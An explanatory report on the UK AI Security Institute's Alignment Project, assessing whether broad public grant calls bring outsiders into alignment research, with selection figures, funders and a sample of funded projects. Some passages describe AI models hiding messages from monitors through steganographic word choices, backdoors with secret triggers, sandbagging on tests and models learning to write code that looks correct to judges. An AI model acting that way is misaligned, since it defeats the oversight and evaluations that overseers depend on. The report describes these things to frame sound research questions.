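# Public Open Calls as a Way to Recruit Mathematicians and Other Outsiders into AI Alignment Research

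## What is a broad public call, and who counts as an outsider to alignment research?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Governments have begun to fund some of it through broad public calls, which invite researchers from many disciplines to propose their own projects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched one such call, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Funders hope that these calls will draw in mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists, economists and cognitive scientists who have never worked on alignment. The grants may instead go to people who would have worked on alignment anyway, or to newcomers who continue their old research and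 describe it in alignment terms.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* similarly describes the field as the study of how to build AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and stays under human control. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls for work on designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and on stopping systems that do. Specialists often call the second kind of work "AI control" and keep the word "alignment" for the first, but both count as alignment research in the wide sense.

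### A judge who cannot check the answer

Developers train language models partly by reward. A model produces an output, a person or another model rates it, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as raters can tell true answers from false ones, because the true answers then get the high ratings.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a chapter of the institute's research agenda, describes a case where training on human judgments stops working. A model writes code for judges who cannot tell, from reading it, whether or how it will run. If the model offers an untidy program that works and a tidy one that fails on rare inputs, a judge who prefers the tidy one rewards the faulty program, and the model gets a little better at writing code that looks tidy. Running the code would help, but a legal contract cannot be tested that way. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026)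 use the contract example in *How to Avoid Debate* and point out that having a person read a long contract carefully to produce one training label would cost far too much.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. A leading proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei put it forward at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge does not have to find a flaw unaided, because the opponent gains by pointing it out. In a first toy experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a picture. Having two agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

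Later experiments used human judges and language models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises these experiments as finding that judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. But the problem remains open. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments on four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

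### What each discipline might offer

**Theoretical computer science** has long studied what a weak checker can verify with help from a powerful party it does not trust. Irving and colleagues drew on that work to show that a judge who examines an answer directly can settle only problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that is quick to check, as a completed sudoku does, whereas a judge who hears a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for more results of this kind, and for proofs that certain oversight schemes cannot work, which could save developers from building them.

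**Mathematics** can help clarify what a model has learned from its rewards. As UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains, infinitely many functions fit the same training examples but differ elsewhere, so a model that answers checkable questions truthfully may not answer other questions truthfully. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the judge of a debate sometimes errs. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, the error rate can settle near the rate of corrupted feedback. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems where a learner with a perfect judge needs to make at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*.

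**Economics** treats the model as an informed party whose aims may differ from those of the people who reward it, and studies which rules would give it an incentive to be honest. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points to theories of persuasion, disclosure and contracts. Some of these need to be adapted before they apply to advanced AI. For example, one result on the best contract for an agent whose possible actions are unknown assumes that no action could severely harm the employer, which may not hold for advanced AI.

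**Cognitive science** studies the human judge. People often make the same errors, so adding raters does not necessarily cancel them out. UK AISI asks whether it would help to weight ratings by confidence, pool them, or let raters talk to each other first. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats one of these shared errors as a challenge for scalable oversight.

Much of this case comes from the funder, which wanted to attract proposals. The case shows that each field has a plausible connection to the problem, but it cannot show that specialists who answer a call will work on that connection.

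### Open invitations, single plans and direct approaches

A broad public call is a government-led invitation for research proposals, open to many disciplines and approaches, with applicants choosing their own projects. In one such call, the Alignment Project, the UK government offered grants to researchers "from computer sciences to cognitive science". UK AISI arranged its research questions by discipline so that economists, for example, could easily find the ones in their field. It also invited proposals outside its list from anyone who saw a connection with their own work. In its launch post on the forum LessWrong, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

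A call can be public without being broad. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, and it too accepted ideas beyond the institute's priority areas. But UK AISI addressed the call to "leading AI experts", so a number theorist would probably have thought it was meant for other people.

A focused programme uses public money to fund one technical plan and chooses teams to supply its parts. If the plan were debate, the funder might pay complexity theorists to design the rules, psychologists to test them on human judges and engineers to train the debaters. Newcomers can enter the field this way too. Because the funder has already decided what is relevant, teams are less likely to do irrelevant work, but all their work depends on the plan being sound. In a broad call, applicants first judge for themselves what is relevant, often before they know the field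 well, and reviewers have to catch their mistakes.

Funders and companies can also approach people by name, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it recruited Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist. This suits a recruiter who already knows whom to ask, whereas a public call may reach people no recruiter has heard of. Approaching one person can also affect other people's work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on debate, one researcher credits a grant that Aaronson holds from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The acknowledgements mention no government alignment call. Some of the work that broad calls are meant to produce therefore appears without them, and any estimate of their effect has to allow for that.

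### Outsiders, entrants and what a grant changes

An outsider is a researcher whose published work before the call lies outside alignment, whatever their discipline. A mathematician who has published on debate as an alignment method is therefore an insider, while a machine learning engineer who has worked only on making image recognition faster is an outsider. Anyone can check a researcher's publications, but this definition misclassifies some people as outsiders, such as those who have followed alignment closely for years without publishing on it. An outsider who receives a grant to work on alignment is an entrant.

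Additionality is the part of the funded alignment work that would not have happened without the grant. Evaluators can't measure it from the funded work alone, because it depends on what the same people would have done otherwise. They usually estimate it by comparing grant winners with near misses, applicants who came close to winning.

Transfer means using an established method from another field on a question that alignment research needs answered. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system, Alice, who defends a claim by saying that most papers in a field, two thirds of them, correctly support it. A second system, Bob, checks whether she is lying by drawing a paper at random from that two thirds. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers correctly support it, so Alice has wrongly counted at least a sixth of them. Bob's chance of drawing one of these is therefore at least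 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four. At that rate, ten independent draws would expose her about 94% of the time.

If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win at once if he shows that so few errors would overturn her argument. They set the threshold using fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily small changes to the inputs can flip a result. Theorists had already defined this measure to study how many queries an algorithm must make. Li and colleagues found that it also governs how efficiently a debate can expose a false claim, at least when debaters break claims into parts and the human judge is a black box.

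Relabelling means describing a research programme in a funder's terms while leaving its questions and methods unchanged. It can resemble transfer, since both start from old tools. Chen and colleagues work with interactive proofs, which date from the 1980s, and they say that earlier results "do not immediately carry over" to AI safety. Those results assume a computation that somebody can write down in full, but a verifier can only put questions to human judgement, not look inside it. A paper that restated the old theorems and called the verifier a human would have been relabelling. Chen and colleagues instead looked for conditions under which a proof would still hold when it relies on human judgement, and found one in tasks whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong.

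Retention concerns what happens afterwards: whether an entrant is still working on alignment once the grant has ended.

A researcher can be counted as a successful outside recruit without doing any additional alignment research. Ines, an invented example, proves theorems about networks of unreliable sensors and has never published on alignment. She applies to a broad call, writing "human overseer" where she used to write "sensor", and wins a grant. Over two years she publishes three papers, thanking the funder in each, with the theorems she had already planned to prove. Any simple count would include her as an outsider who entered the field and was productive, but she has changed only her vocabulary, and the grant has produced no additional alignment research. If she keeps using the new vocabulary after the money runs out, a careless surveyor will also count her as retained.

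Suppose Ines learns during the grant that human judges tend to make the same mistakes, while her theorems apply only to sensors that fail independently. If she then proves a new theorem for shared errors, that counts as transfer. It may still lack additionality if a colleague had already persuaded her to take up that question before the call opened. If the grant did make the difference but she returns to sensors when it ends, the funder has gained a useful theorem but not a lasting recruit.

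### From hearing of a call to staying in the field

A broad call succeeds in recruiting an outsider to alignment research only if that person hears of it, applies, is selected, changes direction, produces something useful and stays. Evidence that outsiders complete one of these steps is only weak evidence that they complete the next.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that can mislead |
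|---|---|---|
| Hear of the call | A survey of researchers in the intended fields, including those who did not apply | Press coverage |
| Apply | Applicants' earlier publications | A large number of applications |
| Be selected | Success rates for outsiders and for insiders | A list of the winners' disciplines |
| Change direction | Questions and methods before and after the grant, set beside those of near misses | A proposal in the vocabulary of alignment |
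| Produce something useful | Use of the results by other alignment researchers or by developers | A paper that thanks the funder |
| Stay | Publications and jobs some years after the grant | Intentions reported in the final months of funding |

UK AISI received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project's first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The call clearly reached many people, but these totals do not show how many applicants were outsiders. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project therefore helped fund a paper on alignment, but the acknowledgement does not show whether the researchers were new to the subject, or whether they would have written the paper with only the Coefficient Giving grant.

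Losses at each stage compound. In an invented example, 30 of 60 grants go to outsiders, half of those outsiders change direction, half of that group produce something useful, and half of those who do so stay. The call then gains about four lasting recruits. That could be a good result if one of them solved an important problem, and an entrant who proves one valuable theorem and leaves has also contributed.

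A call may also influence people it does not fund. A rejected applicant who spent a month reading about scalable oversight might go on to work on it with other funding. That would be a benefit of the call, but it would make the grants look less effective when funded applicants are compared with those who narrowly missed out, because the second group would have moved towards alignment too.

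## How did the UK's Alignment Project invite and select researchers?

The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025, the day ministers announced it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the opening budget as more than £15 million and lists nine partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the AI company Anthropic. In it, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic partner, said the project should speed up the work of leading alignment researchers and also "attract brilliant minds from other fields". In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK's AI Security Institute welcomed people who were only starting to explore the subject and said it would need researchers who "may have never considered this topic before".

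The institute also sought out researchers directly. In August, Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist and one of the three researchers who first proposed debate, posted on a forum for users of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. He wrote that the project wanted more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification, including people new to safety research (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He invited forum members to request a place at a conference in London at the end of October. The conference came too late to produce applicants for the first round, but his post also advertised the fund.

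### Eligibility and support

Researchers of any nationality could apply from a university, non-profit or company in any country, subject to financial and legal checks. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. Most PhD students could therefore join a project but not lead one. Independent researchers could apply alone or in pairs, and the institute might match them with an organisation to administer the grant.

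The rules favoured applicants with a research record. When someone asked whether career changers could apply, UK AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work "in the field". On the application form, it asked for the team's top five previous outputs relevant to the proposal. Grants could not pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

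The call was open to any discipline, but these conditions suited established researchers who could apply what they already knew. A professor of information theory who had published on hidden messages could meet them without having written about AI. A software engineer who wanted to become a researcher would have struggled, as would a mathematician whose papers had no bearing on the proposed project.

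Grants typically ran from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders could consider larger ones. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits across the whole project. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offered grantees "an expert researcher with context in alignment to bounce ideas off". A theorist who needs little computing might gain more from those conversations than from the credits. Such a colleague might have told Ines, the invented sensor theorist, in her first week that human judges share errors.

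The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it was paying for them directly. A newcomer on one of the shortest grants could spend much of the time learning the subject. The money could support PhD students during the project but was not meant to cover a whole four-year doctorate.

The funders would normally pay grantees monthly in arrears, after they reported on agreed milestones. If grantees could not finish, the funders could stop the grant or ask for part of the money back unless they had valid reasons. That may worry a mathematician whose conjecture could turn out to be false. But UK AISI accepted research papers as deliverables and said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work.

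### Questions for each discipline

UK AISI ordered the chapters of its research agenda roughly from the most theoretical discipline to the most empirical. A typical entry describes a problem, explains why it matters for AI, breaks it into smaller questions and suggests reading.

UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* starts with a weakness in monitoring. Developers can look for dangerous plans by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning before it answers. This fails if the model can hide messages in ordinary prose, a technique called steganography. In an invented code, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. A text with 20 such choices could carry one of about a million messages without a reader noticing anything odd.

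The institute asks theorists how much information a model could hide in natural language, and whether they can prove limits on what could survive defences such as paraphrasing. Rewording the text at random would destroy the synonym code, but not a code based on the order of the arguments if the paraphraser kept that order. The institute also points out that the most secure methods of hiding messages usually need deeper computation than a language model performs internally, and nobody knows whether a model could learn them.

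A second question in the same chapter is about backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary testing may miss them. The institute asks for a natural class of functions that defenders can efficiently protect against backdoors but that no algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. A cryptographer or learning theorist could work on this without adopting any particular view about future AI.

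UK AISI asks complexity theorists several questions about prover-estimator debate, a newer version of debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, judges how likely each claim is to be true. The existing proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, which quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. UK AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary and asks theorists to prove it or find a counterexample. It also asks which natural assumptions would allow a faster algorithm. The answers would help determine whether the proof's guarantee could apply to a system that someone can build.

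The chapter on cognitive science also covers prover-estimator debate. UK AISI wanted researchers to run it with human participants and measure how well it works, since nobody had tested it empirically. Economists can study when debate fails as a result of debaters having their own aims and choosing what to reveal. The reading for that question includes work by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economic theorists who later won a grant.

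Debate runs through several chapters of the agenda. In its LessWrong post, UK AISI said some areas were more detailed because its teams and collaborators had worked on them, and told readers not to treat the extra detail as a ranking of importance. Even so, outsiders looking for well-defined problems will find more of them in the most detailed areas. The call allowed a broad range of work, but the problems it described in most detail resembled those of a programme focused on debate.

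### Applying and being assessed

UK AISI's *How to apply* set this timetable for the first round:

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Applications open |
| 11 August | The institute answers questions in a webinar |
| 10 September | Deadline for expressions of interest |
| 17 September | Applicants learn whether they are on the shortlist |
| 15 October | Shortlisted teams submit full proposals |
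| 5–19 November | Applicants learn the funding decisions |

Outsiders had six weeks in the middle of the northern summer to hear of the call, read enough about alignment to find a suitable problem, and write a short first-stage application. Applicants could use up to 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget.

A short form makes applying easy for newcomers, but just as easy for alignment researchers who already have a proposal. The institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to two of its earlier programmes to apply to the Alignment Project, and anyone could submit several distinct ideas. There may therefore be more applications than applicants, and some applicants had already approached the institute.

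Every proposal had to pass five tests:

- It had to be relevant to the project's aims.
- The plan had to be feasible.
- The idea had to go beyond a small improvement on existing work.
- The results had to be usable by developers, policymakers or other researchers.
- The team had to have the expertise and resources to deliver.

An outsider with an unfamiliar method might do well on originality, but none of the tests gave credit for being new to alignment. They also didn't assess whether the research would go ahead without the grant. UK AISI's *Grants* told applicants to the institute's earlier Challenge Fund to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's closest equivalent was the budget statement, where applicants had to justify their need for financial help. Such a statement is weak evidence that the research depended on the grant, because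 every applicant has a reason to claim the need.

Institute staff called Research Sponsors assessed the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted team then had up to four weeks to develop a full proposal with an assigned sponsor, who could advise on the scope, methods, risks and budget. According to UK AISI, this work also covered each project's "theory of change", its account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the finished proposals. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel, so that they could not argue for projects they had helped write.

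A sponsor could help an outsider substantially by noticing that a theorem depends on an assumption that fails for language models, and suggesting a better question before any money is spent. But the sponsor might only help the applicant describe an existing project more persuasively. Comparing the full proposal with the expression of interest, which records what the applicant wanted to do before the sponsor became involved, gives a partial check on which happened. If the question or method changed, and not just the wording, the process probably redirected some research.

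### How many got through

The institute shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects. At most 12.6% of applications therefore reached the shortlist, and at most 7.5% won a grant. Among shortlisted applications, about 59% won a grant.

Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, where outsiders had the least room to explain an unfamiliar idea. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results, and the roughly 700 unsuccessful applications at this stage received no individual feedback. A rejected economist could not tell from the decision whether they had misread the problem or explained a good idea badly.

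The 41 shortlisted proposals that did not receive grants are the obvious near misses to compare with the funded ones. Those applicants also had the chance to spend several weeks discussing alignment with a specialist, so the comparison would not capture the effect of those conversations.

Applications came from 42 countries and the funded projects from eight, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This could be because most of the applications, or most of the strong ones, came from those eight countries, rather than because reviewers favoured some countries.

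The expression of interest also asked for a link to the applicant's research profile or career history. The institute therefore has much of the data it needs to count outsiders at each stage and compare their success rate with insiders'.

### Who paid

The first budget was too small for the proposals the institute liked. On 27 November 2025, eight days after the last planned date for decisions, Irving (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that his team had found about 100 "very promising" applications. He estimated the funding gap at £13 million to £17 million and appealed for new funders.

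In February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the new money. The other new partners were Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The nine partners from the launch were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, AWS, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds UK AISI itself.

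Companies that build advanced AI were thus helping to fund research into whether it can be controlled. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that the project could support. The project's rules allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so this assurance matters, but it applies only to OpenAI.

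Some partners also ran their own part of the funding. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) reported that two of its researchers were among four in Canada whose projects received funding through CIFAR's programme. An applicant's grant might therefore come from a funder other than UK AISI, possibly on different terms.

Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, which is best read as an upper bound. In February the institute described the £27 million as "available", so it may have included uncommitted money, and if it also included cloud credits, the average cash grant was smaller. According to a later statement on the project's website, the first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, which would put the average close to £450,000.

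Irving's figures suggest a lower cost per project. If the funding gap he described was in addition to the original £15 million, funding about 100 proposals would have cost between £28 million and £32 million, or roughly £300,000 each. At that price, £27 million would have paid for about 90 projects. The institute funded 60, and its announcement does not distinguish proposals that reviewers rejected from any it could not afford. This matters for measuring additionality because if a funder runs out of money, the proposals just below the line may be almost as good as those above it, which makes the unfunded applicants a fairer comparison group. If reviewers found serious faults in the other 41 proposals, those applicants might have produced less alignment research even with a grant.

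### The second round

When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer, and it repeated this on its research agenda page in March. By August, it had changed the notice on the project's website to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason in the notice, but said it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

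The institute had told unsuccessful applicants in 2025 that they could revise and resubmit their proposals in a later round. A second round would also have given outsiders who missed the first deadline nearly a year to learn about alignment before applying. Without it, this call's results come only from researchers who could respond within six weeks.

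## Were the funded researchers new to alignment, and did the grant bring them in?

When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it linked to a full list of awardees and said their projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. A project's field does not show whether its lead was new to alignment, so an evaluator has to check what each lead had published before the call opened in July 2025.

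The sample is small, consisting of ten projects described by the institute or the grantees' own institutions. UK AISI's announcement covers three. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two, and ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, adds one. The other four are the Canadian projects that Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes as joining the Alignment Project. She does not say whether the institute counts them among its 60.

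### Ten projects sorted by earlier work

A lead counts here as already in alignment if they had published at least one paper on making AI systems behave as intended, or on detecting or containing systems that do not. Leads who had published on machine learning but not on alignment count as machine learning researchers, and everyone else counts as outside both fields. A project with several leads takes the category of the lead closest to alignment. Because one paper is enough, a complete search of the leads' publications could only move projects to a category closer to alignment.

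| Project leads | Subject of the grant | Earlier work | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design | Deep learning, then safe AI design | Alignment |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models can tell a test from real use | Security and safety of language models | Alignment |
| Zhijing Jin | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Moral judgement and cooperation in language models | Alignment |
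| Benjamin Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerous system | Reinforcement learning | Alignment (doubtful) |
| John Duchi | Data that would make AI agents reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics and optimisation | Machine learning |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | More predictable training | String theory; theory of neural networks | Machine learning |
| Linglong Kong | Corrective training for deployed models | Statistics and machine learning | Machine learning |
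| Bei Jiang | Measuring very rare failures | Statistics and machine learning | Machine learning |
| Yonatan Kahn | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Particle physics; theory of neural networks | Machine learning (doubtful) |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economic theory | Outside both (doubtful) |

Four of the ten projects had a lead who was already in alignment, five came from machine learning, and one came from outside both.

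LawZero is the clearest insider. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, co-wrote a paper proposing Scientist AI in February 2025 and launched LawZero that June, weeks before the call opened. The grant therefore supports a plan he had already published. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also lists him on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, but its press release does not explain what part, if any, the board played in choosing projects.

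The ELLIS team's earlier work was just as close to the subject. Abdelnabi had co-written a paper on test awareness in May 2025, and Andriushchenko had worked with staff of the UK institute on a 2024 benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

Bergemann and Morris are the clearest newcomers to alignment. They are known for mechanism design, which studies how to set rules that produce a good result even when people have private information and their own aims. The only reason for doubt is that Bergemann had already started to study AI as a market, having co-written a paper earlier in 2025 on how companies should price access to large language models.

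Silverstein was new to alignment but not to AI. She is a physicist known for her work in string theory and cosmology, but in 2022 she and G. Bruno De Luca had published a machine learning method called Energy Conserving Descent. Her project tests this method, which is an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Ganguli, her partner on the grant, had worked on the theory of neural networks for more than a decade.

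Whether Van Roy was already an alignment researcher depends on how widely one defines alignment. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper showing that common ways of training on human ratings can reward responses that people would not prefer, which counts as alignment under a wide definition. Under a stricter definition, limited to research on severe risks from advanced AI, he was an outsider until this grant. It funds a mathematical model of how training could produce a system that "poses catastrophic risk", as Stanford MS&E describes it. He also takes part in Duchi's project, which would move into alignment if every participant were counted. Depending on these choices, three to five projects have an insider. Kahn is a particle physicist who had co-written a paper on the theory of deep networks in 2023. If that is too little to make him a machine learning researcher, two projects fall outside both fields.

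Six of the ten projects went to outsiders, a group that includes machine learning researchers who have never worked on alignment. Far fewer went to people from outside AI research, the group the call's publicity emphasized most.

Ten projects are too few to say much about all 60. Even if the ten were a random sample, four insider projects among them would be compatible with anything from about 10 to about 41 in the full list. The sample wasn't random, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, and universities tend to publicise grants won by well-known staff. It also includes no cognitive scientists or complexity theorists, although the call was meant to attract both. Chen and colleagues credit the Alignment Project for their work on interactive proofs, which suggests that some of the money reached complexity theorists.

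Sorting projects by their leads also leaves out the people the leads hire. ELLIS Institute says its grant will pay for five researchers to work full time for two years. If some of them are doctoral students who would otherwise have studied something else, the project will have brought newcomers into alignment even though an insider leads it.

### Newcomers and additional work

A project led by insiders can still consist entirely of work that would not have happened without the grant. The five ELLIS researchers will supply ten years of work between them. If all five would otherwise have worked on other subjects, the grant adds ten researcher-years to alignment, even though a count of project leads new to the field would not include their project. An outsider's project may add nothing if the outsider was about to do the same work with other money.

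Silverstein's project probably contains some of each. She and De Luca had been developing their optimiser for years and would presumably have continued without the grant. UK AISI's description starts with work that any machine learning funder might support, such as testing the method at a larger scale and checking whether a change to the model's architecture makes it faster. The description then moves to whether a more predictable optimiser could steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. If the grant made a difference, it was most likely to the work on that last question and to the computing power available for the larger tests.

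The economists already have a paper out, seven months after the award. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses how to set rules for an AI agent when its preferences and abilities are unknown. One of its examples is sandbagging, in which a capable system deliberately does badly on a test. Neither of the funded economists was known for work like this before the call. The paper's acknowledgements list an Alignment Project grant for financial support and Jacob Pfau, a member of the institute's alignment team, for helpful conversations. The economists' questions also seem to have changed during the grant. In February, UK AISI described two strands of the project: how AI systems adapt to users' preferences over time, and how designers might use what a system remembers or forgets. None of the paper's five worked examples is about memory.

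This is the best evidence in the sample that the call changed what somebody worked on, but it is weakened by the economists' other possible ways into the subject. Their co-author Andrew Koh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Columbia University, and the paper also thanks Gillian Hadfield and Anton Korinek, who had both written about advanced AI for years. Bergemann had his own recent interest in language models. The acknowledgements don't rule out that the three would have written a similar paper a year later without the grant, or that a colleague at DeepMind suggested it first.

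Some grantees also had other support. Jin, Kong and Jiang all hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which provide several years of research funding. LawZero launched with philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences, which also helps fund the Alignment Project.

Theorists who did not win a grant also had other sources of funding. Lechner and colleagues studied debate with support from Canada's natural sciences research council, and one of them also had money from Coefficient Giving and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One researcher on Li and colleagues' debate protocol had support from an AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation.

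This other money was limited when the call opened. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Transformer called it the largest philanthropic funder in the area and disclosed that it is also Transformer's main funder. The UK call opened with more than that, so philanthropists probably could not have paid for every good proposal the institute received. That makes it more plausible that the grants had some effect overall, but it isn't evidence about any particular grantee, since a professor with an endowed chair, for example, can often change subject without asking a funder.

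Grantees could say why they applied and what they would have done without the grant, but the announcements from Stanford, CIFAR and Amii include no such statements. The CIFAR and Amii announcements quote a government minister, two programme directors and Amii's head of AI trust and safety, but none of the grantees.

UK AISI's announcement also does not mention a plan to evaluate whether the grants brought people into alignment. Any official evaluation would still be at an early stage, because nobody can measure retention until the grants end. The institute recommended projects of up to 24 months, so the longest grants from the first round should run until about 2028.

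### Comparing the funded with the near misses

An evaluator could track one lead researcher from each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, 60 funded and 41 not, and check after, say, three years who had published on alignment. If the funded researchers had published on it much more often than the unfunded ones, the grants probably had an effect.

The groups are small, so chance alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that 50% of the 60 funded leads publish on alignment and 30% of the 41 near misses do. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the gap between them, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 41), or just under 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap would run from about 1 to 39 points, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

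Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with no more than a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. That requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is roughly 27 points. If the true gap were 20 points, the study would fail to detect it almost half the time.

Outsiders are of most interest, since insiders will mostly publish on alignment whether or not they win. If half of each group were outsiders, the evaluator would be comparing 30 people with about 20. The standard error would rise to nearly 14 points, and the evaluator could reliably detect only a gap of about 38 points or more.

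Adding the roughly 700 applications that failed at the first stage would lower the smallest detectable gap from 27 points to about 19. The gap could not fall much further, because there would still be only 60 funded projects. Many of those applications were also much weaker, which would make the comparison less fair. A second round of the same size, with the same success rate among shortlisted proposals, would also have lowered the gap to 19 points, while comparing funded projects only with near misses. The institute's decision not to run a similar programme in 2026 therefore also makes the first round harder to evaluate.

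**Selection on merit.** The institute's reviewers tried to pick the best proposals, and the people who wrote them may have been more likely to publish on alignment anyway. Suppose 40% of the winners would have published without a grant, compared with 30% of the near misses. If 50% of the winners publish, the grants have raised their rate by 10 points, but simply comparing winners with near misses gives a difference of 20.

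The usual remedy is to compare only the proposals that scored just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, because reviewers could easily have ranked them in the opposite order. But with 15 proposals on each side, the standard error would be about 17.5 points, and the study could reliably detect only a gap of 49 points or more. The evaluator has to choose between this fair but very imprecise comparison and a more precise one that probably overstates the grants' effect.

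This problem is less serious if the 41 lost out only because of the funding gap that Irving described, and not because reviewers found them weaker. They would then make a fair comparison even without the narrow band. The institute holds the reviewers' scores, which would show the reason.

Some applicants who narrowly missed a grant will have found another funder. Suppose that 15 of the 41 did, and that 9 of those 15 went on to publish on alignment, compared with 3 of the 26 who found no other funding. Then 12 of the 41, or about 30%, would have published.

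The comparison group should include the 15 applicants who found other funding, because some of the winners would also have found another funder without this grant. The 15 were probably stronger or more determined than the 26 who had no funding, so dropping them would leave an unfairly weak group. Only 12% of the 26 published, and comparing the winners with them alone would widen the gap to 38 points.

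Keeping them in can make the grants look less useful than they were, though. If Coefficient Giving would have funded an applicant whom the UK funded first, it can now fund somebody else. Alignment research may still gain a project, but a study of the 101 would miss it because the researcher running it would not be among them.

Counting papers that mention alignment would exaggerate the effect of the grants, because winners have a reason to describe their work in alignment terms, while applicants who narrowly missed funding and returned to their old fields do not. Specialists could instead judge the papers without seeing the authors' names or the acknowledgements, and compare the questions the papers address with those the same people studied before the call.

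Following the funded researchers is a more reliable way to find their papers than searching acknowledgements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) credits the Australian AI Safety Institute and the government department that houses it. Both are part of the coalition behind the Alignment Project, but the acknowledgement does not mention the project or one of its grants. A search for papers thanking the Alignment Project would miss this one, while counting every paper that thanks a partner might credit the project with work it did not fund.

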